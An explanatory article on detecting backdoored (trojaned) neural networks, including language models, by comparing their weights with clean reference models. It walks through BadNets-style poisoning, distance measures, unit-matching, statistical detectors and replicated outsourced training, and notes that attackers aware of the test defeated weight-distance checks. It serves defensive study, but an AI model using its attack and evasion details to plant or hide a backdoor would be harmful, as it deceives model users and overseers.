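# Detecting Neural Network Backdoors by Comparing Model Weights with Clean Reference Models

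## Backdoored models, reference models and the detection problem

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right output on a set of examples. A backdoor is a second behaviour that somebody has trained into the same weights. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. They use "backdoored", "trojaned" and "poisoned" interchangeably for a model with a backdoor, and "clean" or "benign" for a model without one.

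Many detection methods search for the trigger, while another family compares the suspect model's weights with those of models that the defender believes to be clean. If an attacker has trained a second behaviour into the network, its weights should differ from those that honest training would have produced, and a defender may be able to measure the difference. Whether this works depends on how far a backdoor has to move the weights and how much clean models differ from one another.

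### A backdoor in a digit classifier

The best-known early demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a public set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied a random sample of the training images, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label (labelling a 7 as a 1, for example). They then added the copies to the training set and trained a standard network on it.

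When trained on clean data, this network classifies 99.5% of test digits correctly. Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored versions, one for every ordered pair of different digits. On ordinary images, the backdoored versions' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and some were slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, every version gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time.

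Here the bright pixel is the trigger and "1" is the target label. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has tampered with. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it as

α = |D_p| / (|D_p| + |D_b|),

with D_p the poisoned examples and D_b the benign ones, so that 1,000 poisoned images among 9,000 honest ones give α = 0.1. The digit attack works at that rate. Much lower rates can be enough: Guo and colleagues cite a face-recognition attack with an attack success rate above 90% at an α of about 0.0001, or one image in ten thousand. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Testers compute it only on inputs whose true label is something other than the target, because any decent clean model reads a 1 as "1", bright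 pixel or no bright pixel.

There is a catch in defining a backdoor by the suspect's outputs alone. Write A(x) for the input x with the trigger applied, and t for the target label. The obvious definition asks that the backdoored model output t on A(x) although the correct label of x is something else. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, point out that a silly "trigger" passes this test on any model whatever: throw the image away and substitute another one from the target class. They therefore add the condition that a clean model should not output t on A(x) either. With f_b for the backdoored model and f_P for the clean one, the requirement becomes

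f_b(A(x)) = t, where f_P(x) ≠ t and f_P(A(x)) ≠ t.

Whether a behaviour counts as a backdoor depends on what an honestly trained model would have done with the same input. Because the definition already refers to a clean model, comparing a suspect model with a clean reference is a fairly natural way to look for a backdoor.

### What the defender holds

Gu and colleagues imagine a user who lacks the computing power to train a network. She sends her data and a description of the architecture to an outside trainer and gets weights back, or she downloads a finished model and adapts it. Before accepting a model, she measures its accuracy on examples she has held back. A malicious trainer can change the data and the training procedure in any way, and can even set the weights by hand. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) worry about an easier attack in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*,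 the final report on the TrojAI programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In this attack, someone fine-tunes a well-known open model (trains it a little further) to contain a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. Users of language models also download adaptors, small add-on sets of weights that alter a larger model. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* that these can carry backdoors too.

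In all these cases the defender has the suspect model's weights and usually a modest amount of clean data, but does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's architecture rather than its weights. A buyer can check the network definition against the published one but has no such check for the weights, so Reese and colleagues set architectural backdoors aside.

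Measuring accuracy on clean test images does not reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the bottom right corner, where the trigger appears, is dark in the original digits, so a test set from the same source never contains the trigger, even if it is ten times as large. Guessing the trigger is also hopeless, because an MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible patterns, roughly 10^236.

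Small losses of accuracy are not a reliable sign of a backdoor. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues made three backdoored versions of a traffic-sign detector, each triggered by a different sticker: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. On signs without stickers, the clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, respectively. All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with their trigger stickers as speed-limit signs. The flower-trigger network was more accurate than the clean one, so any accuracy threshold that rejected it would also have rejected the clean network.

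Inspecting the weights looked more promising. When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns) of a backdoored digit network, some filters appeared only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, though some neurons in a later layer fired only when the trigger sticker was present. A defender could not have observed this without the sticker, and could hardly have known which of the digit network's filters were odd without a clean digit network to compare them with.

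### Three kinds of reference

The most direct approach is for the defender to train clean models herself, using the recipe that the suspect model's trainer claims to have followed. This takes the recipe, clean data and computing power, which are much of what she lacked when she went to an outside trainer. She also has to train several models because, as Reese and colleagues observe, networks that start from different random weights end up with significantly different weights. She must measure the clean-to-clean spread, the distance between clean models, before she can call a suspect's distance from them unusual. With this approach she has to trust almost nobody, but her own training data may still be poisoned, since nobody can check every example in a data set gathered from the web.

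If someone made the suspect model by fine-tuning a published base model, the defender can download the base and use it as the reference, but must trust its publisher. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only a little, so subtracting the base weights leaves a small difference in which to look for odd behaviour. Reese and colleagues say that a shared source model made detection "significantly easier".

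An experiment in *BadNets* shows why a backdoored reference model is a problem for weight comparison. Gu and colleagues backdoored a network for US traffic signs, then retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and left the earlier, convolutional layers unchanged. The resulting network was slightly more accurate on clean Swedish signs than one built from a clean US network (74.9% against 72.7%), but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger, a sticker, was present. The neurons that had fired on the sticker in the US network still did so. They were in a convolutional layer, where subtracting the US network's weights from the Swedish network's gives exactly zero. A defender who used the backdoored US network as the reference would therefore have found no difference in the layers that recognised the trigger.

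The remaining option is a collection of models labelled as either clean or deliberately backdoored. The defender trains a classifier on their weights and applies it to the suspect model. Only the clean models are references in the strict sense; the others serve as examples of how backdoors change weights. Building such a collection takes a lot of training and storage. The TrojAI testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and the weights take up about 3.26 terabytes. Large models need the most storage per model. A set of 1,200 image classifiers from June 2020 takes up 123 gigabytes, while 24 language models from April 2024 take up 305.

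A defender who uses a public collection doesn't have to train the models herself, but she has to trust the labels and hope that the backdoors in the collection resemble the one she may be facing. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which trains simple classifiers of this kind, lists its dependence on "a sufficient amount of representative training models" as a limitation. Representative models are hard to get because nobody has a sample of the attacks that real attackers will use.

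### How weight comparison differs from other methods

Weight comparison does not require running the suspect model on any input, whereas trigger reconstruction does. In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches, often one label at a time, for a small change to the input that pushes many different images into the same class. If she succeeds, she has the trigger or something close to it, which is much better evidence than a suspicious score. But the search can be slow. Reese and colleagues report that on one set of object detectors, several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average for a single model, where the rules allowed ten minutes. The search also raises false alarms, because clean networks also have small patterns that flip their outputs. To inspect activations, the defender feeds inputs to the model and records which neurons fire, hoping that inputs carrying the trigger will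 stand apart from the rest. She needs a few such inputs in her sample, even if she cannot tell which they are. Comparing weights takes very little time once the references exist, but it produces only a number, and she learns nothing about the trigger from it.

### Distances and error rates

Put all the weights of a model in a fixed order and they form a vector. For the *BadNets* digit network, adding up the layers gives about 281,000 entries. The Euclidean distance between two weight vectors w and v is

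‖w − v‖ = √( Σ (w_i − v_i)² ).

If a suspect model has only three weights, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and its reference has (0.2, −1.0, 1.6), the differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, and the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The distance measures how much the weights have moved in total, but not where. Shifting each of the digit network's 281,000 weights by 0.01 gives a distance of about 5.3, and so does shifting a single weight by 5.3.

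A detector turns such distances, or the output of a classifier, into a score for each suspect model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

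The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold the defender chooses. If she flags every model that scores above 0.5, she catches one of the two backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.7 she catches the same backdoored model and flags no clean ones. The AUC is 0.83 at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is partly why the TrojAI evaluators adopted it. They had first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and Reese and colleagues report that the competing teams then spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, time they could have used to improve detection.

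Even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If one downloaded model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that catches every backdoored model with a false positive rate of 1% would flag the one real case and about ten clean models in every thousand. Roughly ten alarms in eleven would be false. In a test collection where half the models are backdoored, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

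Total variation distance compares two probability distributions. It is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one event. Draw an example at random from the clean digit data, and another from a training set with a poisoning rate of 0.1. The event "the bottom right pixel is bright" has probability 0 in the clean data and 0.1 in the poisoned set. No other event separates the two by more, since the remaining 90% of the poisoned set has the same make-up as the clean data, and so the total variation distance is 0.1, exactly the poisoning rate. Tang and colleagues write the quantity in a slightly different form,

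d(D, D′) = sup_h [ E_D h(x, y) − E_D′ h(x, y) ],

where x is an input, y its label, E an average over the distribution named below it, and h any function with values between 0 and 1. The best choice of h is 1 wherever D gives the example a higher probability than D′ does, and 0 everywhere else, which brings back the largest difference over events. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Nothing in the definition is special to images and labels. Clean training with a random seed also draws from a distribution, one over weight vectors, and training with a backdoor draws from another.

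## Measuring the distance from a set of clean models

Suppose the defender has trained several clean models and wants to know whether a suspect with the same architecture belongs among them. The simplest rule is to measure the Euclidean distance from the suspect to each clean model, and to flag the suspect if even the smallest of these distances is too large. In the notation of Tang and colleagues, ω_b is the suspect's weight vector, {ω_P} is the set of clean weight vectors and θ is a threshold. The defender flags the suspect when

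min ‖ω − ω_b‖ > θ, with ω running over {ω_P}.

She takes the minimum because a suspect that closely resembles any one clean model may well be clean too. Tang and colleagues use the rule only in their theory. The two weight-based detectors in their experiments check for dominant neurons and for unusual responses to small input changes, so their accuracy doesn't show how well this rule works.

### Setting the threshold

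To set the threshold θ from the spread among clean models, the defender can divide them into references and test cases, then measure the distance from each test case to its nearest reference. With 19 test cases, she can set θ to the largest distance. A new clean model trained in the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of landing above θ, which is a false positive rate of 5%. For a 1% rate, she needs 99 test cases in addition to the references.

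This works for any distribution of distances, but it assumes that an honest trainer would have used the defender's training recipe. If the supplier trained for longer or with a different learning rate (the size of each training step), a clean suspect could lie beyond θ.

The spread also depends on how much the runs have in common. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which is about proving that somebody really carried out a training run, works with two distances. A verifier takes saved weights from the middle of the run, repeats the next k steps on the same data in the same order, and measures how far her result lies from the weights that the trainer reported. This is the reproduction error. The reference distance d_ref separates two complete runs with the same data and architecture but different starting weights and a different data order. The verifier then chooses a threshold δ so that

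largest reproduction error < δ < d_ref.

The reproduction error is negligible at k = 1 and grows with k. A threshold based on independent runs would therefore be much too high for a suspect model that shares its starting weights with the references.

### Why clean models lie far apart

Training usually starts from random weights, and each step uses a small random batch of the data, so two runs with different seeds start in different places and take different steps. They can reach different solutions even though both are learning the same task. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed one copy slightly, and trained both copies to the end on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two copies to different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went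 on, and networks already pre-trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pre-training made some language models less stable. Even a defender who knows the supplier's random seed may fail to reproduce the supplier's weights, because tiny differences in how two machines round their arithmetic can have the same effect as the disturbance in the experiment.

Much of the distance between two models may have nothing to do with what they compute. Write one layer of a network as

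z′ = σ(Wz + b),

where z holds the layer's inputs, W its weights, b its biases and σ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Let V be the weights of the next layer, and let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Replacing W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ leaves the network's function exactly as it was, because the next layer undoes the reordering. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier. Only the random seed decides which of them a training run ends up in.

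A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the effect on distance. Let σ be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 3, and the second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight −1, with no biases. The network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂),

so that f(2, 1) = 5. Listing the incoming weights first and the outgoing ones last gives the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, −1). Now swap the two units. The vector becomes (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 3), and f(2, 1) is still 5, as is every other output. The differences are 1, −1, −1, 1, 4 and −4, and the distance is √36 = 6. By contrast, lowering the outgoing weight 3 to 2 moves the weights by a distance of only 1 and changes f(2, 1) from 5 to 3. A defender who went by distance alone would worry about the wrong one.

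ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. With c = 10, the first unit in the example gets incoming weights (10, 0) and outgoing weight 0.3, which moves the vector by √(9² + 2.7²), or about 9.4. The distance grows without limit as c increases. Ainsworth and colleagues mention rescaling and the possibility of moving features between layers, but they leave open how much these symmetries matter in practice.

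### Matching hidden units before comparing

A defender can correct for permutation symmetry by reordering the suspect model's units to match the reference's before measuring the distance. Ainsworth and colleagues offer three ways to do this. The first runs both models on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. The second pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. The third, which takes much more computation, searches for the reordering that gives the best-performing average of the two models.

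Pairing by weights means choosing the reordering π that minimises ‖ω_A − π(ω_B)‖². Since reordering does not change a vector's length, this is the same as maximising the inner product of ω_A and π(ω_B). In the two-unit example, each unit can be written as a vector of its two incoming weights followed by its outgoing weight. The original network has units (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, −1), and the swapped network has the same two in the other order. Pairing first with first and second with second gives inner products of −3 and −3, a total of −6. Pairing crosswise gives 10 and 2, a total of 12. Each network's weight vector has a squared length of 12, so the squared distance is 24 + 12 = 36 for the straight pairing and 24 − 24 = 0 for the crosswise one.

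In deeper networks, the choice for one layer affects the choice for the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best overall reordering is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Their approximate algorithm fixes every layer except one, solves the pairing problem for that layer, which is easy, then moves on to another and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to a few minutes.

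To judge the result, they blend the two models' weights in varying proportions and measure how much the loss, the quantity training is meant to reduce, rises. This rise is called the loss barrier. After matching, the barrier vanished for networks trained on MNIST and for sufficiently wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It fell by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and narrow networks also kept a barrier. Matching can therefore make two independently trained models compatible enough to average, but it hardly reduces the distance between them, which limits its use to a defender.

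In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) measured this on pairs of clean models trained with different seeds, with five trials for each kind of network.

| Data and network | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), small fully connected network | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
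| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |

Their explanation uses the singular values and singular vectors of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs and in which directions. Ten models trained from different seeds had almost identical singular values in their hidden layers and differed mainly in their singular vectors. Matching aligns the directions of strong stretching, which largely determine a layer's output, but aligns the other directions much less. After matching, the weights can therefore still be far apart even if they are similar in most of the ways that matter for ordinary inputs.

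Reordering the units does not change the singular values of the weight matrices, so a defender could compare those values without matching units first. Ito and colleagues studied only clean models, so their work does not show whether a backdoor would noticeably change the values. Some detectors avoid matching more crudely, by sorting each layer's weights.

### How long a shift must be

Variation in the distance between clean models can hide a backdoor, whereas a large distance would be only a minor obstacle if it were constant. An idealised calculation shows how much the effect of this variation depends on what the defender knows.

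Suppose a model has d = 1,000,000 weights, and clean training draws each weight independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1. The defender knows the distribution's centre μ. Backdoor training draws the weights in the same way, then adds a fixed shift s. The aim is to find how long s must be for the average backdoored model to be two standard deviations farther from μ than the average clean one.

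If the defender knows nothing about the direction of s, she can measure the squared distance ‖w − μ‖². For a clean model this is a sum of a million squared Gaussians, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation √2,000,000, or about 1,414. A shift adds ‖s‖² on average, so she needs

‖s‖² = 2 × 1,414 = 2,828, and therefore ‖s‖ ≈ 53.

The distance rises only from 1,000 to about 1,001.4. In general, the required shift for a model with d weights has length (8d)^(1/4), which is about 532 for ten billion weights.

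If she knows the direction of s, given by a vector u of length 1, she can compute the inner product u · (w − μ). This measures how far the suspect has moved in that direction and ignores movement in the 999,999 perpendicular directions. For a clean model, the result follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shift s adds its full length to the result, so a shift of length 2 is enough for detection.

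Either way, a gap of two standard deviations gives an AUC of about 0.92. A threshold set at two standard deviations above the clean mean flags about 2% of clean models and half of the backdoored ones. For a shift of length 10, detection is practically perfect when the direction is known, but using length alone gives an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

Knowing the centre also helps, though much less. If the defender measures from one randomly chosen clean model, the difference between that model and a clean suspect has a variance of 2 in every coordinate, and the shift must have a length of about 75. Estimating the centre by averaging ten clean models reduces that length to about 56.

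Real networks violate nearly all of these assumptions. Their weights are not independent, and layers differ in scale. They also have no single centre, because reordering a network's hidden units gives another equally good set of weights that training could have reached. Averaging several networks whose units are in different orders is unlikely to produce a working network. Backdoors in independently trained models are also unlikely to change the weights in the same direction, because the units that respond to the trigger may be units 3 and 40 in one model and 17 and 22 in another.

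The ResNet20 measurements give some idea of how far real models depart from the Gaussian assumptions. Over five trials, the distance between clean models had a mean of 710.8 and a standard deviation of 16.3, or 2.3% of the mean. Under the Gaussian assumptions, the distance between two clean models with a million weights each would average 1,414, with a standard deviation of only 0.07% of the mean. A network would need fewer than a thousand independent weights to produce variation of 2.3%. Five trials give only a rough estimate, but the measured variation is about thirty times what the assumptions predict.

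These numbers also give the size of the weight shift that would make a backdoor noticeable. If the shift is at right angles to the difference between the clean models, the two distances combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. To raise the distance by two standard deviations, from 710.8 to 743.3, the shift must be √(743.3² − 710.8²) ≈ 217 long, or 31% of the ordinary distance between clean models, compared with 5% in the Gaussian case. After matching, the mean is 661.1 and the standard deviation 12.5, so the required shift falls to about 184, which is still more than a quarter of the distance produced by changing the random seed. Detection is easier if the reference models start from the same weights as the suspect, because the units then tend to stay in the same order and the clean-to-clean spread is smaller. The two best-documented experiments on comparison with clean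 models alone both have this advantage.

### A distribution fitted to clean face-recognition networks

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, replaced the nearest-reference rule with a statistical model of clean weights. They used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and a data set of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Each backdoor let one particular person (the impostor) pass as another (the victim) when a trigger appeared in the photograph. The triggers ranged from a small white square to a large flower. They trained 30 clean networks and 22 backdoored ones, varying mainly the trigger in 11 of the backdoored networks and its position in the other 11.

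All 52 networks began from the same pre-trained weights, and only two layers near the output changed during fine-tuning. Unnervik and Marcel examined one of these, a matrix of 512 × 1,792 weights. They read it as 1,792 vectors of length 512 and, in a separate analysis, as 512 vectors of length 1,792. The first reading goes as follows:

1. Collect the vectors from 18 clean networks, 18 × 1,792 in all.
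2. Compress each vector from 512 numbers to 76 by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The 76 that they kept account for 95% of the variance.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the compressed vectors. If cluster i has weight π_i, centre μ_i and covariance Σ_i, the density at a vector x is p(x) = Σ_i π_i N(x; μ_i, Σ_i).
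4. Score a suspect by multiplying p(x) over all its vectors, as though they were independent. A low score means that the weights look unlike those of a clean network.

This is a one-class method because it learns only from clean models. Unnervik and Marcel tested it on the remaining 12 clean networks and both groups of backdoored ones. The AUC was 1.0 for both groups under both readings of the matrix.

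Unnervik and Marcel chose the number of clusters with a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. Of the twelve values they tried, the best was 1,792 for the first reading and 512 for the second, in each case exactly the number of vectors that each network supplies. The networks' shared starting point seems a likelier reason for this match than the one Unnervik and Marcel give, which is that training converges to similar weights whatever the seed. If every network keeps its units in the order it inherited, the 18 versions of a given vector will be close together and form their own cluster. Networks trained from separate random weights would have their units in different orders, and the experiment doesn't test the method on such networks.

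The perfect score also comes from few networks. With 12 clean models and 11 backdoored ones in each group, an AUC of 1.0 means that all 132 pairs were ranked correctly. It does not give a false positive rate, because Unnervik and Marcel had too few networks to set a threshold on one batch and test it on another. Even if a threshold fixed in advance had classified all 12 clean networks correctly, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The backdoor training also gave extra weight to the impostor and the victim in the loss. If the clean runs had no comparable weighting, some of the detector's success may come from that difference rather than from the backdoor.

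Unnervik and Marcel acknowledge that nobody can say in advance how many clean networks are enough. They also acknowledge that they knew which layers the fine-tuning had altered. A defender without that knowledge would have to fit a separate mixture to every suspect layer and find a way to combine the scores.

### Comparing the work of several trainers

A defender who lacks the computing power to train any clean models can pay several outsiders to do the same training, then compare the models they return. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for clients of cloud companies. The client does not know which servers are honest, but she assumes that at least a fraction r of them are, and that the dishonest ones do not collude.

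One of the n servers, the primary, carries out the whole training run in stretches of k steps and returns the weights after each stretch. For a few stretches, chosen at random, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other servers. She then proceeds like this:

1. She measures the distance between every two of the n returned models and sorts the results.
2. If rn servers are honest, then rn(rn − 1)/2 of these distances are between two clean models. She looks for that many consecutive values in the sorted list with the smallest variance, and treats them as the clean-to-clean spread.
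3. She takes the primary server's distances to all the others and looks among them for rn − 1 values that could have come from the same distribution. To decide, she uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
4. If the test rejects every such group at the 1% level, she concludes that the primary server has cheated.

If 8 of 16 servers are honest, 28 of the 120 pairwise distances are between clean models, and the primary server needs 7 matching distances to pass. The client never trains a reference model and doesn't need to know beforehand which of the returned models are clean. Step 2 assumes that honest servers produce similar results and that each dishonest server's results differ from them in a different way.

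In the main experiments, Jia and colleagues used eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones, each with a different backdoor. Most of the tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and covered five passes through the data, halfway through a training run of 200. Over 15 runs with various settings, they judged 239 of 240 servers correctly (99.6%). The one mistake was classifying an honest server as dishonest. They also judged all five servers correctly in a small news classification test with the language model BERT.

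The method is good at detecting departures from the agreed training, which is slightly different from detecting backdoors. In some runs, the starting weights already contained a backdoor, and honest servers that continued the training passed the test, as they should. One type of backdoored model stayed equally far from the clean models even when its attack succeeded no more often than chance.

The test also depends on clean models staying close to one another. When the stretch of training began from random weights, accuracy dropped to 74.0%, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is sensitive early on. When the client raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest servers' results varied so much that the client could no longer identify the clean group. Jia and colleagues consider both limits minor because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted early, and the client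 sets the learning rate. The test also needs about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy. With fewer, Jia and colleagues used a different outlier test, with a cut-off they admit was somewhat arbitrary.

Computation is a further constraint. Suppose a run has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps and the client replicates five of them. If a dishonest server tampers with only one stretch, the client has a 5 in 45 chance (11%) of checking it. With 16 servers, the replication adds 150,000 steps to a run of 90,000. Three servers would add only 20,000, but that gives too few distances to form a clean group unless the client gives each server the same job several times. Jia and colleagues expect that the attacker has to keep reinforcing the backdoor. If so, he has to tamper with many stretches, and the client is more likely to check one of them.

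They compared five ways of measuring the distance between two models. Two of these use the weights, directly or after matching the units by the method of Ainsworth and colleagues. Matching made almost no difference, since all the models had started from the same weights a short time before. The other three use what the models compute:

- the difference between their outputs on a set of clean inputs, taken before the final conversion to probabilities;
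- centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations inside the two networks;
- Zest, which blanks out parts of some reference images, records how each model's answers change, and summarises the pattern in a simple linear model for each image.

All five separated the honest servers from the dishonest ones when the attacker did not know about the test. An attacker who knew about the test defeated the weight distance by producing backdoored models that were as close to the clean models as the clean models were to one another.

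Jia and colleagues therefore prefer distances based on outputs or internal representations. Large networks have many more weights than they need, so two models can have nearly the same weights and still behave differently on some inputs. The two-unit network showed that models can also behave identically with very different weights. Every backdoor must change the model's behaviour, so a distance that measures behaviour leaves the attacker less room. Their default is Zest because it examines the neighbourhood of each reference image as well as the image itself. Attackers who knew about Zest, and even knew which reference images the client would use, got closer to the clean models but did not reach them. The study did not test an attack tailored to CKA, so its resistance is less certain. However, Zest requires running the model on suitable data and works only for classifiers. Jia and colleagues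 knew of no equivalent for models that generate text or images.

Federated learning involves a similar comparison. Many participants, such as hospitals or phone users, each train a shared model on their own private data and send the change in weights to a coordinator, who averages the changes and distributes the new model. Any participant can send a change that contains a backdoor. The coordinator can look for changes that lie far from the rest, by distance or by direction, and she doesn't need to match units because all participants start from the same weights. But honest participants' changes also differ because their data differ. A hospital that treats mostly children will send a different change from one that treats the elderly, so the clean-to-clean spread includes differences in data as well as the effects of random seeds. If the coordinator sets a strict threshold, she excludes honest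 participants with unusual patients, whose data may be the most useful for improving the shared model. In some systems she cannot compare the changes because encryption lets her see only their sum.

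## How training moves the weights: the linearised model and the neural tangent kernel

Whether a backdoor shows up in the weights depends partly on how far the attacker has to move them. Tang and colleagues treat this as a problem in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. The model first learns the normal task, reaching the clean weights ω_P, and then learns the backdoor task from there, reaching ω_b. Both sets of weights come from the same training run, so different starting weights and reordered hidden units add nothing to the difference ω_b − ω_P, and its length is the distance that learning the backdoor moved the weights.

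### Replacing the network with a linear model

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but very small changes to the weights have nearly proportional effects. Write f(x; ω) for the output on input x with weights ω. The gradient φ(x) = ∇f(x; ω_P) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight changes. The first-order expansion around the clean weights is

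f(x; ω) ≈ f(x; ω_P) + φ(x) · (ω − ω_P).

The linearised model uses the right-hand side in place of the network. It is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

The two-unit network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), has the weight vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, −1) and gives 5 on the input (2, 1). At that input, its gradient with respect to the weights is (6, 3, −2, −1, 2, 1). If the first weight rises from 1 to 1.1 and the fifth from 3 to 3.1, the linearised model adds 0.6 and 0.2 and gives 5.8. The real network gives 5.82, because it multiplies those two weights together. If both weights rise by 1 instead of 0.1, the linearised model gives 13 and the real network 15, so a change ten times as large increases the error a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.

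### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the output on some input x′ is too low by an amount e, and the trainer corrects it with one small step of gradient descent on half the squared error. With learning rate η, the step moves the weights by ηeφ(x′). In the linearised model, the output on any other input x then rises by ηe φ(x) · φ(x′). The inner product

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It gives the strength with which training on x′ affects the output on x.

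In the two-unit network, the gradient on the input (1, 2) is (3, 6, −1, −2, 1, 2). Its inner product with the gradient on (2, 1) is 44, and each gradient's inner product with itself is 55. Dividing 44 by 55 gives a similarity of 0.8, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Their main result is that as every hidden layer of a feed-forward network becomes infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function that does not change during a limited period of gradient descent training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates this result. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed that the linearised model describes the whole course of training in this limit.

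A network with one hidden layer illustrates why the linearised model is more accurate at larger widths. Suppose the layer has n units, the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and the output is divided by √n to keep it at a moderate size. The squared length of the gradient is then an average over the units, which approaches a constant as n grows. Changing one output by 1 therefore takes a weight change of about the same total length at any width. In a wider network, this change is spread over more weights, so each moves by only about 1/√n, and the error of the linearised model also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

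This is a problem for a defender who measures only distance. In the previous section's idealised calculation, a shift in an unknown direction had to be longer to stand out in a model with more weights. The length of the shift needed to change a fixed set of outputs doesn't grow in this way.

### The shortest change that gives the required outputs

An attacker wants to change the outputs on n inputs by the amounts δ = (δ₁, …, δ_n), with zeros for the clean inputs whose outputs should not change. The n gradients form the rows of a matrix Φ. In the linearised model, a weight change Δ produces these output changes exactly when ΦΔ = δ. A network with many more weights than inputs has infinitely many such weight changes, and gradient descent on the squared loss selects one of them.

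Every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of the rows of Φ, so the total change is one as well, and Δ = Φᵀa for some vector a. Substituting this into ΦΔ = δ gives ΦΦᵀa = δ. The matrix ΦΦᵀ holds the kernel values between all pairs of inputs. Calling it K gives a = K⁻¹δ, and therefore

Δ = ΦᵀK⁻¹δ and ‖Δ‖² = δᵀK⁻¹δ.

Δ is the shortest weight change that brings the training errors to zero in the linearised model. Any other solution differs from Δ by a vector v with Φv = 0. This v is at right angles to every gradient and hence to Δ, so the squared length of the other solution is ‖Δ‖² + ‖v‖². The argument requires linearly independent gradients (so that K has an inverse), a small learning rate, and training until the errors vanish.

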